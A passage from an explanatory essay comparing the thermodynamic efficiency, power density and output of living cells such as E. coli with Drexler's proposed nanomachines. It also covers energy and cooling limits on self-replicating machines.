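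In *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), the mathematical physicist David Ruelle derived the general inequality again without England's assumption of random forces, and found a closely related version that also holds for quantum systems. His proof treats each group of arrangements as a collection of nearly stable states and requires these to settle down quickly compared with the time it takes to go from one group to the other. Ruelle considers the physical ideas serious and thinks crude probability estimates can still be useful, since only their logarithms matter, but he adds that the biological discussion needs further scrutiny.

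Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, makes a more serious objection. England's simple bound assumes that each replicator has a constant chance per second of copying itself, and that each has a constant chance per second of turning back into its ingredients. Kolchinsky shows that these two assumptions contradict each other. For a population of n replicators, they lead to

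dissipation per copy ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n.

The right-hand side grows without limit as the population grows, so no finite dissipation could satisfy the inequality for every n.

A chemical example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a molecule X copies itself by converting an ingredient A, so that X + A becomes 2X. The reverse reaction requires two X molecules to meet, so its rate is proportional to n², not n, where n is the number of X molecules. A single X might also turn back into A by itself. But thermodynamics fixes the same ratio of forward to backward flow for both routes between A and X. If X mostly decayed this way, most new X would also form directly from A rather than by copying, and X would not really be a replicator.

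Real replicators avoid the contradiction because they usually decay into something other than their ingredients. The RNA replicator's bond normally breaks by reacting with water, but copying is reversed by a reaction with pyrophosphate, which is released when the bond forms. England assumed that this reversal is slower than the reaction with water. Kolchinsky cites experiments with plenty of pyrophosphate in which the reversal took about a minute per nucleotide, compared with about 4 years for the reaction with water.

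The same problem affects the *E. coli* estimate. England assumed that a true reversal is less likely than every peptide bond breaking, which he estimated to have a probability of about exp(−6.7 × 10¹⁰). Kolchinsky questions whether anyone can be sure that a reversal by another route, perhaps with the parent cell running part of its metabolism backwards, is even less likely.

The observed death rate of bacteria is about 5 in 10,000 per generation. Kolchinsky put that rate into England's bound and got a minimum dissipation of 7.6 kBT for copying an entire cell, less than the energy of one ATP molecule. *E. coli* dissipates about 50 billion times as much. The bound is therefore almost uninformative with the observed death rate, and it doesn't show that a cell could copy itself while dissipating only 7.6 kBT.

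The general inequality for groups I and II survives this criticism, but the figure of 42 kBT is in doubt because it depends on the relative odds of two events too unlikely ever to be observed. If true reversal is the rarer event, the minimum is at least that high and *E. coli* is as close to it as England thought. Otherwise the minimum could be lower, and the case that cells are near the energy limit is weaker. Kolchinsky's objection doesn't help the case for a speed limit either, because it removes a supposed link between dissipation and growth rate.

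### Growth efficiency

Microbiologists more often measure yield, the share of their food that bacteria turn into new cells. *Thermodynamic Limits and Optimality of Microbial Growth* (Saadat, Nies and colleagues, 2020) traces these measurements to Jacques Monod's work in the 1940s. Roels later defined the thermodynamic efficiency of growth as the actual yield divided by the highest yield the second law allows.

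This maximum depends on the food. Chemists rank foods by their degree of reduction, which counts the electrons each carbon atom can pass on to oxygen. Biomass scores about 4.2, glucose 4, methanol 6 and oxalic acid 1. A food that scores above 4.2 contains enough energy for all its carbon to become biomass, but some of the carbon in a lower-scoring food has to supply energy. Roels found that efficiency is rather low on foods at either extreme.

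In 1983 Westerhoff, Hellingwerf and van Dam reported that microbes grow with a low thermodynamic efficiency that suits the highest possible growth rate. They treated the cell as an energy converter that breaks down food to build biomass. Like a machine that follows Jacobi's theorem, a cell that grows as fast as possible has to give up some efficiency.

This is consistent with England's finding because the two efficiencies have different baselines. Growth efficiency counts all lost free energy as waste, whereas England's minimum includes the heat a cell must release to make a durable copy in 20 minutes. A bacterium can therefore have a low growth efficiency and still release only a few times its minimum heat.

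*A Trade-off between Force and Flow May Lead to Reduced Entropy Production* (Droste, Remeijer and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the converter model's results hold only near equilibrium, where microbes don't usually operate. The broader idea that cells favour growth rate over yield has held up better. *Integrative Thermodynamic Strategies in Microbial Metabolism* (Bekker and Ebenhöh, 2025) says that this is often true but not always, depending on the nutrients available and on stress.

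Growing slowly doesn't necessarily save energy. A cell has to repair itself and pump back ions that leak through its membrane, even when it isn't growing. In the standard model,

energy per unit of biomass = G + M/μ,

where G is the cost of growth itself, M is the energy spent on upkeep per second by each unit of biomass, and μ is the growth rate. Suppose upkeep takes 10% of a fast-growing cell's energy. If the cell grows ten times more slowly, upkeep costs ten times as much per unit of biomass, and the total energy nearly doubles. Up to a point, then, a microbe can improve its yield by growing faster.

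The energy a microbe needs to grow also depends on its growth conditions. Wray and Gorman-Lewis (2023), in *Bioenergetics of aerobic and anaerobic growth of Shewanella putrefaciens CN32*, grew a bacterium that can oxidize its food with either oxygen or iron. Above 30 °C, it used three to five times as much free energy per unit of biomass with iron as with oxygen. One organism's energy use can therefore vary by almost as much as the gap England calculated for *E. coli*, so a ratio for one broth doesn't tell us how efficient a species is in general.

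### The protein cost of efficiency

Cells often give up efficiency because it takes a lot of protein. For a reaction that an enzyme speeds up, Droste and colleagues write the net rate in a form equivalent to

v = E k[1 − exp(−F/kBT)],

where E is the amount of enzyme, F is the driving force per reaction, and k combines the enzyme's top speed with how fully its reactants occupy it. The expression in brackets also appeared in the simplest model of an ATP motor.

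As in that model, a small driving force lets many reactions run backwards. Reducing the driving force from 1 kBT to 0.1 kBT saves 0.9 kBT per reaction, but the cell then needs almost seven times as much enzyme for the same output, even if k stays the same. The cell has to make the extra enzyme and fit it in, which leaves less protein for everything else, including the ribosomes it needs to grow.

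Bacteria have two ways of breaking down glucose that illustrate the trade-off. Both turn one glucose molecule into two pyruvate molecules, but the Embden–Meyerhof–Parnas pathway makes two ATP and the Entner–Doudoroff pathway makes only one. Bekker and Ebenhöh describe work by Flamholz and colleagues, who used measured enzyme speeds to estimate how much protein each pathway requires. For the same ATP output per second, the Entner–Doudoroff pathway needs only a fifth as much protein. It stores less of the glucose's energy in ATP, which leaves more driving force to push the reactions forward.

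| | Embden–Meyerhof–Parnas | Entner–Doudoroff |
|---|---|---|
| ATP per glucose | 2 | 1 |
| Protein needed for the same ATP per second | 5 | 1 |
| ATP per second from the same amount of protein | 1 | 5 |
| Glucose per second used by that protein | 1 | 10 |

The values in the last three rows are relative. A cell with plenty of glucose but little protein to spare does better with the pathway that has half the yield.

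### Overflow metabolism

When yeast or *E. coli* grows slowly with oxygen, it burns glucose completely. At higher growth rates, it breaks some of the glucose down only partly, into ethanol or acetate, which it releases even though oxygen is still available. Biologists call this overflow metabolism. It yields less ATP per glucose molecule, so a fast-growing cell needs more glucose to make the same amount of biomass.

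The usual explanation is again the amount of protein required. Partial breakdown needs less protein for the same ATP output, so the cell can make more ribosomes and grow faster, but its yield is lower.

Another explanation is that cells can dissipate only so much free energy per second. Niebel and colleagues inferred such a ceiling from experimental data and built it into a detailed model of metabolism. Saadat and colleagues obtained similar behaviour from a much simpler model. It assumes a ceiling on dissipation and that partial breakdown of glucose dissipates less free energy per unit of biomass than complete burning. Below a growth rate of about 0.33 per hour, or one doubling every 2.1 hours, the model cell burns all its glucose completely. Above that rate, it gradually shifts to partial breakdown. The predictions agree well with experiments.

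The ceiling is only a pattern in the data, without a theoretical explanation, though if it is real, it directly links energy to growth rate. Saadat and colleagues mention older studies that count against it. In those, oxygen use stayed constant above a certain growth rate while the cells fermented additional glucose, which should have increased their total dissipation. Limits on heat or on the cell's other resources might explain overflow just as well.

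### Can faster growth dissipate less?

If partial breakdown has a lower driving force, a cell that switches to it might dissipate less per second even while growing faster. Droste and colleagues investigated this possibility. In an ordinary chemical reaction, a higher rate requires a higher driving force, so faster reactions produce more entropy per second. But a cell can also speed up a reaction by making more of its enzyme.

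The first system studied was a small model network with a limited amount of enzyme. The best strategy there can be to use a shorter pathway with a lower driving force and put a lot of enzyme into each of its few steps. Output then rises even though the driving force has fallen.

For a growing cell, entropy production per second equals the growth rate times the free energy dissipated per unit of biomass, divided by temperature. When the growth rate doubles, entropy production falls only if the cell dissipates less than half as much free energy per unit of biomass as before. Droste and colleagues tested three models of yeast growth against experimental data, but the data were not good enough to settle whether real cells ever produce less entropy when they grow faster. Their paper describes the experiments needed to find out.

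More recent evidence makes it less likely when the carbon source limits growth. Bekker and Ebenhöh calculated the free energy microbes get from breaking down food for each unit of biomass they build. In carbon-limited experiments with yeasts and bacteria, it was roughly 300 to 400 kilojoules per mole of carbon in the biomass, whatever the growth rate and whether or not the cells released ethanol or other overflow products. Fast-growing cells got less energy from each glucose molecule but used more glucose.

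If free energy per unit of biomass stays constant, dissipation per second rises in proportion to growth rate. This pattern also fits poorly with the assumption of Saadat and colleagues that partial breakdown takes fewer resources, although Ebenhöh co-wrote both papers. Over the range of these experiments, cells can grow at quite different rates with nearly the same energy per unit of biomass.

When cells ran short of nitrogen, phosphorus or sulphur rather than carbon, they consistently used more free energy from food for each unit of biomass. Bekker and Ebenhöh suggest that the cells may rely on less efficient pathways to free up protein for capturing the scarce nutrient, use more energy to import it, or maintain a larger energy supply to drive its uptake. The data don't show which explanation is right, but cells with food to spare evidently don't minimize their energy use.

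### What "thermodynamically optimal" means

Saadat and colleagues conclude that biologists don't agree on what it would mean for a microbe to be thermodynamically optimal. One meaning is that the microbe's yield is close to the maximum for its food. Another is that it grows as fast as possible without exceeding a limit on dissipation. England's work suggests a third, that it releases close to the minimum heat for its growth rate and durability.

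Cells can rank differently by these standards. A bacterium that switches to overflow metabolism moves further from the maximum yield, but it may have to switch to stay under a ceiling on dissipation. Under England's bound, a cell that falls apart more easily could grow faster for the same heat. Few microbes are that fragile, presumably because they would do badly in other ways.

Each standard also has to match the conditions in which a species evolved. Saadat and colleagues doubt that evolution has optimised microbes for growth at the dissipation ceiling, because the ceiling matters only when sugar is plentiful, which is rare in nature. They suggest that alternating scarcity and plenty might still favour cells that can switch. It is also unclear how the three limits fit together, or whether a single cell could be close to all of them at once.

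## Power density and output of cells and designed machines

How fast a bacterium grows depends on how quickly its machines work, how many fit inside it and how much each adds at every step. The same three quantities determine what a factory of designed nanomachines could make, so they allow a comparison between cells and the machines Drexler has proposed:

throughput per volume = operations per second per device × devices per volume × product per operation.

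### From one ribosome to a whole cell

Microbiologists have measured these quantities in *E. coli*. When the bacterium divides every 24 minutes, each working ribosome adds about 21 amino acids a second to the protein it is building. A cell has about 72,000 ribosomes, of which about 80% are working at any moment, in a volume of roughly 2.5 cubic micrometres. That is 23,000 working ribosomes per cubic micrometre. Each operation adds one amino acid, so the throughput is

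21 × 23,000 × 1 ≈ 480,000 amino acids per second per cubic micrometre.

A cubic metre of such cells would make about 300 kilograms of protein an hour.

The doubling time provides a check. The whole cell adds 1.2 million amino acids a second, and its proteins contain about 2.5 billion, so making a second set at a constant rate would take 34 minutes. But the cell is also making more ribosomes, so the rate grows in proportion to its protein. The doubling time is therefore 34 × ln 2, or 24 minutes, which matches the observed time.

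A ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids, so it could copy its own protein in about six minutes. The cell takes four times as long to double because its ribosomes also have to make all its other proteins. Faster ribosomes would shorten the doubling time only if the supply of amino acids and energy kept up.

### Measured power densities

*Life is widely—and plastically—dissipative* gives the power consumption of fast-growing *E. coli* as a few hundred thousand to a million watts per cubic metre. A cubic metre of bacteria weighs about 1,100 kilograms, so this is roughly 300 to 900 watts per kilogram. A person uses about 100 watts, or 1.4 watts per kilogram.

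Ribosomes account for only part of the bacterium's consumption. Adding one amino acid takes about four ATP, so the throughput calculated above requires 150,000 watts per cubic metre. Biologists cannot fully explain where the rest goes. The thesis quotes a 2023 study by Mori, Hwa and coworkers, who found that a cell makes almost enough ATP for protein synthesis while turning glucose into building blocks, which leaves most of the energy from fermentation and respiration unaccounted for. Some of that energy may serve purposes that nobody has identified, but the gap is a reason not to infer the efficiency of a whole cell from that of its best-understood machines.

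The albatross and the Boeing 747 also rank differently on power density than on efficiency. Dividing each flyer's speed by the efficiency AI Impacts calculated for it gives the power it consumes per kilogram.

| Flyer | Conditions | Efficiency | Power consumed per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross | Flying at 15 m/s | 1.4–3.0 kg·m per joule | 5–11 W |
| Boeing 747-400 | Fully loaded, cruising at 250 m/s | 0.39–0.83 kg·m per joule | 300–640 W |

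The 747 is less efficient than the albatross and uses about 60 times as much power per kilogram. A growing bacterium uses about as much power per kilogram as the 747.

Small engineered motors had a much lower power density in the 1990s. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, describes commercially available rotors about 1 micrometre thick and 100 micrometres in radius. In electric fields above 100 million volts per metre, they delivered 10,000 to 100,000 watts per cubic metre, or about 4 to 40 watts per kilogram if they had the density of silicon. Ordinary electric motors with brushes were typically 55–75% efficient, and brushless ones were up to 95% efficient.

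### Drexler's designs

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler analysed machines with stiff, diamond-like parts that would work in a vacuum instead of water. The table lists his projections for four of them. Energies are in zeptojoules (1 zJ = 10⁻²¹ joules), and kBT at room temperature is about 4 zJ.

| Design | Speed | Energy lost | Power density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrostatic motor, 390 nm wide | 800 million turns/s | Under 1% of the power handled | 4 × 10¹⁴ W/m³ delivered |
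| Conveyor mill | 10⁶ molecules/s | 0.001 zJ per molecule delivered | 23 W/kg of heat |
| Manipulator arm | 10⁶ operations/s | 1,000 zJ per atom, for the chemistry alone | 10⁹ W/m³ of heat |
| Mechanical computer | About 10⁹ cycles/s | 0.013 zJ per logic gate per cycle | 10¹² W/m³ of heat |

The mill carries molecules on a belt to the place where they react. The computer uses sliding rods instead of transistors. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, it would fit in a cube 400 nanometres on a side and use 60 nanowatts. Its gates would lose less than a hundredth of the Landauer limit per cycle, which is possible because a logic operation need not erase information. Yet the computer would release a million times as much heat per cubic metre as a fast-growing bacterium, because its gates are so small and switch so often.

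The difference between efficiency and power density is clearest in motors. ATP synthase turning 300 times a second makes 900 ATP a second, storing energy at a rate of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts. If it occupies a cube 10 nanometres on a side, its power density is 70 million watts per cubic metre. Drexler's motor would deliver over five million times as much power per unit volume, although efficiency would rise only from about 90% to 99%. Even if the last few percent of efficiency could not be achieved, nearly all the projected gain in power density would remain.

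Much of this gain comes from running on electricity. For machines that convert chemical energy into mechanical power, Open Philanthropy reports that *Nanosystems* projects more than 10⁹ watts per cubic metre, only about 14 times the power density of ATP synthase. These comparisons favour the protein in one respect, because they leave out the membrane and the machinery that supplies the protons.

A small motor can have a high power density because the electrical force on its rim depends on area. If the field and rim speed stay the same, a motor a thousand times smaller in every dimension has a millionth of the power but a billionth of the volume, so its power density is a thousand times higher. Operating frequency also rises as machines shrink. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argues that making moving parts a million times smaller multiplies their frequency, and a factory's output per unit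 of mass, by a million.

This scaling assumes that smaller parts move at the same speed in metres per second, which proteins don't do. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* gives kinesin's top rate as 200 steps a second, or 1.6 micrometres a second, while Drexler's arm would move its tip at about a centimetre a second. Small size alone therefore doesn't make a machine fast, and the projections depend on stiff parts that can move thousands of times faster than a protein without losing too much energy.

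The highest power densities also probably can't be used in bulk. At 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre, the round figure in *Nanosystems*, a cubic millimetre of motors would handle a megawatt. Foresight Institute's *More energy* quotes Drexler's caveat that cooling would presumably prevent a cubic metre of these motors from running continuously.

### How drag raises the energy per operation

Moving parts meet resistance even in a vacuum. Heat makes the atoms in a solid vibrate, and the vibrations travel through it as sound waves. A sliding part runs into more of these waves from the front than from behind. This drag is proportional to speed, so the energy lost per operation is too, as in Jacobi's motor and slow memory erasure. Heat per second rises with the square of the speed, because a faster machine also completes more operations per second.

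Freitas's figures for a mill illustrate the effect. The mill weighs 6 × 10⁻²⁰ kilograms, and its belt moves at 4 millimetres a second. The first row of the table is Drexler's design, and the other rows assume that drag stays proportional to speed.

| Belt speed | Molecules per second | Energy lost per molecule | Heat per kilogram of mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm/s | 10⁶ | 0.0014 zJ | 23 W |
| 40 mm/s | 10⁷ | 0.014 zJ | 2.3 kW |
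| 4 m/s | 10⁹ | 1.4 zJ | 23 MW |

In the last row, the mills would overheat even though each delivery still uses only about a third of kBT, because a kilogram of them would give off as much heat as a small power station.

A more flexible machine uses more energy for each movement. Drexler's arm would take 10 microseconds to swing its tip through 100 nanometres and would use about 1,000 zJ, ten million times as much per nanometre as the mill. At that speed it could make only 100,000 such movements a second. To make a million a second, it would have to make shorter movements or swing ten times faster. If drag causes most of the energy loss, the faster swing would use about 10,000 zJ per movement.

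The chemistry may use more energy than the transport. Freitas reports Drexler's estimate of about 1,000 zJ per atom, or 10⁸ joules per kilogram of product, for methods not designed to save energy. Nearly reversible reactions might reduce this to 1 zJ per atom, or 10⁵ joules per kilogram. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle has noted that essentially all actual proposals are at the wasteful end of this range.

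*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) estimates that *E. coli* uses 4.8 × 10⁷ joules of glucose per kilogram of new bacterium, about half as much as the wasteful methods. It also describes the energy efficiency of one proposed assembler as "very low". So the case for these machines does not depend on their using less energy per operation than cells, and some of the designs would use more.

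### Output and doubling time

Drexler's arm would perform about 50,000 times as many operations a second as a ribosome, but its advantage in output would be much smaller. Freitas and Merkle note that thousands of arms could fit in a cubic micrometre. The table's figures are for an assumed 2,000 arms, each placing one atom per operation.

| | Ribosomes in *E. coli* | Drexler's arms |
|---|---|---|
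| Operations per second per device | 21 | 1,000,000 |
| Working devices per cubic micrometre | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Atoms per operation | 16 | 1 |
| Atoms placed per second per cubic micrometre | 7.7 million | 2 billion |

The arms' advantage falls from 50,000-fold to about 260-fold because ribosomes are smaller and add a whole amino acid at a time. The comparison still favors the arms, since the bacterium's volume includes everything else it needs to live, while the arms are counted without conveyors, computers or cooling.

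The arms would also use far more energy, so their higher output would not come from higher efficiency. A ribosome uses about 320 zJ per amino acid, or 20 zJ per atom, compared with 1,000 zJ for the arm's chemistry. Part of the difference is that the ribosome joins ready-made amino acids, while the arm has to form nearly every bond in the product.

A single arm would be too slow to make anything large. According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a machine that placed a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram. Drexler's solution was a factory in which huge numbers of small machines work in parallel. The smallest machines build blocks, which larger and slower machines join into bigger blocks, and so on through ten stages. Freitas and Merkle describe the system as weighing about a kilogram and making a one-kilogram product in about an hour. If it could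 make all its own parts, it could also copy itself in about an hour.

The arms would make up only a tiny part of such a factory's mass. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so placing them all in an hour would take about 14 quadrillion arms. At 10⁻¹⁹ kilograms each, they would weigh 1.4 grams. The rest of the factory has to supply molecules, move and join blocks, process instructions and carry away heat. Making the arms ten times faster would therefore raise the factory's output little unless everything else sped up too.

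Other designs would be slower. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a simpler assembler that performs about 200 operations a second and would take about a day to build something as complex as itself. In an essay on home nanofactories, Freitas (2006) assumed a 10-kilogram machine that makes a kilogram an hour, so it would need ten hours to produce its own mass.

All of these are slower than *E. coli*, which can double in 20 minutes. After ten hours of unlimited growth, a factory that doubled every hour would become about a thousand factories, while one bacterium would become about a billion.

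The factory's claimed advantage is in what it could make. Bacteria mostly produce more bacteria, and they need water and nutrients. Drexler's factory would turn simple organic molecules into finished objects of about 20 centimetres, including computers, motors and materials with a tensile strength above 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals. It could also stop copying itself and put all its output into products. Such a factory could matter a great deal even if it copied itself more slowly than a cell.

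### Objections to the projections

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. He argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied in 2003 that his machines had no such fingers. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms in each molecule would stay attached to their neighbours, as in ordinary chemistry.

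Smalley then made a stronger objection, writing that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction, but seldom the one you want. An enzyme guides a reaction with a large, carefully shaped group of atoms, and the known enzymes work in water. Water-based machines could not make silicon crystals or most metals, and nobody had described an equally versatile chemistry that works without a liquid. Drexler answered that holding molecules in position prevents most unwanted reactions, because molecules that never meet cannot react. Where a reaction still went wrong, a designer could choose different conditions or a different product. Smalley thought that very few reactions would work reliably.

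In a commentary on the debate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed out that some enzymes work in organic solvents and even in vapour. This weakens Smalley's claim about water, but it doesn't show that a dry factory could carry out the thousands of different steps required. Experiments would have to determine how long Smalley's list is, and its length affects speed as well as feasibility. A reaction that works only when repeated slowly and checked each time would be too slow for a million operations a second.

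A related problem is that the outer carbon atoms of a very small diamond can rearrange into graphite. Attaching hydrogen to the surface can prevent this. Adamantane, a hydrogen-capped piece of diamond lattice with ten carbon atoms, survives melting at 270 °C. A factory would still have to protect the diamond surfaces while adding atoms to them.

Friction is another concern, since small machines have a lot of surface for their volume. Drexler proposed making the bumps on touching surfaces mismatch. In a bearing described by *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a shaft with six-fold symmetry turns inside a ring with fourteen-fold symmetry. The atoms of the two parts never all line up at once, so the energy barriers to turning are low. The mismatch addresses sticking but not the drag from sound waves, which grows with speed. The calculations assume surfaces with every atom in place, and stray molecules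 could jam the machinery.

Thermal vibration could make an arm put atoms in the wrong place. Drexler designed short, thick arms to keep them stiff and estimated an error rate of one in a trillion. At that rate, a one-kilogram product would still contain about 50 trillion misplaced atoms, so the factory would need spare parts and designs that tolerate faults.

The objection about assembly may be the hardest to assess because it concerns a whole system that nobody has fully designed. For the simple assembler that copies itself in a day, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that Drexler gave no method for separating the copy from its parent without disturbing the conditions inside. Open Philanthropy's interviewees also disagreed about materials and development. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected the approach to work with only a limited range of materials, and another physicist, Richard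 Jones, doubted that soft, protein-like machines could lead to hard ones.

A review by the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific errors in Drexler's calculations but concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. The Academy's verdict seems fairer for the numbers in this section. Calculations can show that a motor's power density breaks no physical law, but not that someone could build the motor or keep it running. None of these objections relies on cells being close to the minimum energy per operation.

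### What researchers have built

Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, divides the path to Drexler's factory into five steps: making chemical changes by mechanical positioning, building a three-dimensional structure that way, then a motor, an assembler and finally a large object. Researchers have taken the first step. In 1990, Don Eigler's team at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface at 4 kelvin. In 2003, a Japanese group used the tip of an atomic force microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back, at 78 kelvin in a vacuum. Researchers later made a rewritable memory that stored a kilobyte in the positions of atoms.

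Progress towards the second step had been much slower. A 2008 theoretical study proposed a minimal set of tools for building diamond, but Rintamaki found no published experiments that directly followed it up. Nobody had built a motor by mechanical positioning when he wrote the review. He thought Drexler's mathematics held up well enough to be interesting, even if real machines turned out slower or weaker than the book suggests.

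The motors that chemists have made by ordinary synthesis fall far short of the projected performance. The dual-ring motor of Wang and colleagues takes about a hundred billion times as long to complete a turn as Drexler's design would.

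## When energy efficiency does limit output

Some of Drexler's machines could outproduce cells while using more energy per atom, but only with enough power and cooling. When either runs short, the energy each operation uses determines how many operations a system can complete per second. Cannell's argument is strongest under those conditions.

### Machines, energy and cooling

Suppose N machines work side by side, each able to complete k operations a second when nothing holds it back. An operation uses free energy E and releases heat H. If the surroundings supply power P and can carry away heat at a rate C, then

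operations per second ≤ min(N × k, P/E, C/H),

where "min" means the smallest of the three. N × k is the machine limit, P/E is the energy limit and C/H is the cooling limit. Raising one of them increases output only if it is the smallest, and only until another takes over.

Efficiency affects the energy and cooling limits but not the machine limit. If every operation must store free energy w, a machine with efficiency η uses w/η per operation and releases w(1 − η)/η as heat. The table compares the energy and cooling limits at different efficiencies with those of a machine that is 50% efficient.

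| Efficiency | Heat per unit of energy stored | Energy limit | Cooling limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.98 | 99 |

Raising a machine's efficiency from 90% to 99% increases its maximum output by only 10% if energy supply is the limit, but elevenfold if the limit is how fast it can shed waste heat. Improving a machine that is already 90% efficient therefore does little for output when energy is scarce, but may help a lot when cooling is the constraint.

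Raw materials can also run short. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) compares the elements in published nanomachine designs with those available at the Earth's surface. Sulphur was the scarcest relative to need, and waiting for it could make copying take up to 41 times as long, however efficient the machine was.

### A film that lives on sunlight

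Energy is most clearly the limit for a replicator that runs on sunlight. Imagine a film of such replicators with 1 gram of dry matter per square metre. Each kilogram stores 20 megajoules, about as much as wood, and the film absorbs 200 watts per square metre, roughly the average over day and night at a sunny site. The time it needs to make its own mass is

t = m × e/(η × I),

where m is the mass per square metre, e is the energy stored per kilogram, η is the share of the absorbed light that ends up stored in new material, and I is the absorbed power per square metre. At 5% conversion, t is 2,000 seconds. At 100% it is 100 seconds, and no redesign could beat that with the same light, mass and composition.

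The possible gain depends on how far the film falls short of perfect conversion. A film at 5% efficiency could become at most 20 times faster, one at 50% twice as fast, and one at 90% only 11% faster, so in this case a film close to the efficiency limit is also close to the speed limit.

A thicker film takes longer to copy itself, because the extra layers add mass without catching more light.

| Dry matter per square metre | Copying time at 5% | Copying time at 100% |
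|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 33 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 10 g | 5.6 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 g | 2.3 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1 kg | 23 days | 28 hours |
| 10 kg | 7.6 months | 12 days |

The replicators' numbers grow exponentially as long as they can spread to empty ground. Once they catch all the light, they add the same mass every second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. At 5% conversion, the film of replicators gains half a milligram per square metre per second, whatever its thickness.

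The same rule applies to a single machine. A spherical machine collects light in proportion to the square of its radius, but its mass grows with the cube, so its copying time is proportional to its radius. Freitas assumed that a machine needs 100 megajoules per kilogram to copy itself, collects light on half its surface and converts 10% of that light. A machine with a radius of 1 micrometre would then take about 3 to 15 hours to copy itself, depending on the brightness of the sunlight.

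No real device can achieve perfect conversion. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (2026), which estimates how fast an automated economy could expand its energy supply, gives a maximum efficiency of about 46% for an ideal solar cell with two absorbing layers. A film with 5% conversion could therefore gain at most a factor of about nine from such cells, before accounting for losses in turning electricity into new material.

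That is still a lot of room for improvement, which is a problem for Cannell. The efficiency that matters here is the share of sunlight that becomes new material, so a 90%-efficient ATP synthase doesn't show that an organism is near the limit on growth in sunlight. Freitas's figures imply that life as a whole stores less than 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Much of that light falls on deserts and open ocean, so the figure is weak evidence about the best plants.

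### Machines packed into a block

For a dense block of machines, cooling can become the limit even when energy is plentiful. Take a cube 10 centimetres on a side, filled with 10²¹ of the imaginary 90%-efficient motors, each 10 nanometres wide and releasing 2 kBT, or 8 × 10⁻²¹ joules, of heat per cycle. Suppose a coolant removes a megawatt from each square metre of the cube's surface, which is roughly the most that boiling water can manage. The six faces then shed 60 kilowatts, which allows each motor

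60,000 / (10²¹ × 8 × 10⁻²¹) = 7,500 cycles per second.

If the motors complete 10 cycles a second, the block gives off 80 watts of heat, and faster motors would increase its output. If they can complete 10,000 cycles a second, the block would give off 80 kilowatts at full speed, so they have to slow down by a quarter. Raising their efficiency from 90% to 99% would cut the heat per cycle to a tenth and let them run at full speed.

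Larger blocks are harder to cool because heat production grows with volume, while cooling grows with surface area. With the same coolant, a 1-centimetre cube could run its motors at 75,000 cycles a second, but a 1-metre cube could run them at only 750. Freitas and Merkle note that one of their assembler designs would have a similar problem if enlarged, since power and materials also have to enter through its walls.

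The heat also has to travel from the middle of the block to its faces. In a flat slab of thickness L that produces heat q per cubic metre and has thermal conductivity κ, the middle is hotter than the faces by

ΔT = qL²/(8κ).

A 10-centimetre-thick slab of diamond generating 60 kilowatts of heat per litre would be almost 40 °C hotter in the middle than at its surfaces. A slab that conducted heat only as well as water would overheat and fail long before it reached a steady temperature. A practical block would probably need coolant channels, which take up space that could otherwise hold motors.

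### Replicators in the open

Machines spread over open ground mostly have to radiate their waste heat into space, which is far slower than boiling water. Freitas calculated how quickly about 10 kilograms of replicators per square metre, covering the whole Earth, could complete their last doubling without raising the surface above a chosen temperature T. Per square metre, the formula is

t = m × Q/(εσT⁴ − S),

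where m is the mass, Q is the heat released per kilogram built, S is the average sunlight that the ground already has to re-radiate, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and ε, the emissivity, describes how well the surface radiates. The calculation uses an emissivity of 0.97 and ignores greenhouse gases, which gives a starting temperature of about 8 °C.

| Surface temperature | Extra heat radiated | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
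|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 20 W/m² | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 100 W/m² | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 720 W/m² | about 2 weeks | about 20 minutes |

Releasing a thousandth of the heat would make the last doubling a thousand times faster. The two columns correspond to the two kinds of chemistry Drexler considered, one wasteful and the other nearly reversible. Freitas knew of no design that could reach the lower heat figure and thought the higher one more likely, especially for machines that had to handle varied raw materials.

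Even a modest temperature rise takes a lot of heat. The 20 watts per square metre in the first row is about 800 times humanity's rate of energy use in 1998, according to the figures in Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I*.

The cooling limit only matters once there are enough machines in a given area. Suppose the replicators could copy themselves in 100 seconds and released 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram. If the surface had to stay below 27 °C, they would reach the cooling limit at about 0.1 grams per square metre. Below that density, their copying speed would determine how fast they multiplied. Above it, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, as in the sunlit film.

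### When fuel and cooling are plentiful

A small machine on its own can waste a great deal of energy without overheating. Compare two imaginary replicators, each a micrometre across and weighing 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. The fast one uses ten times as much energy per copy as the slow one but works a thousand times faster. For simplicity, assume that all the energy becomes heat.

| | Frugal replicator | Fast replicator |
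|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram copied | 10 MJ | 100 MJ |
| Copying time | 1,000 seconds | 1 second |
| Power used by one machine | 10⁻¹¹ W | 10⁻⁷ W |
| Time to grow from one machine to 0.4 g | 11 hours | 39 seconds |

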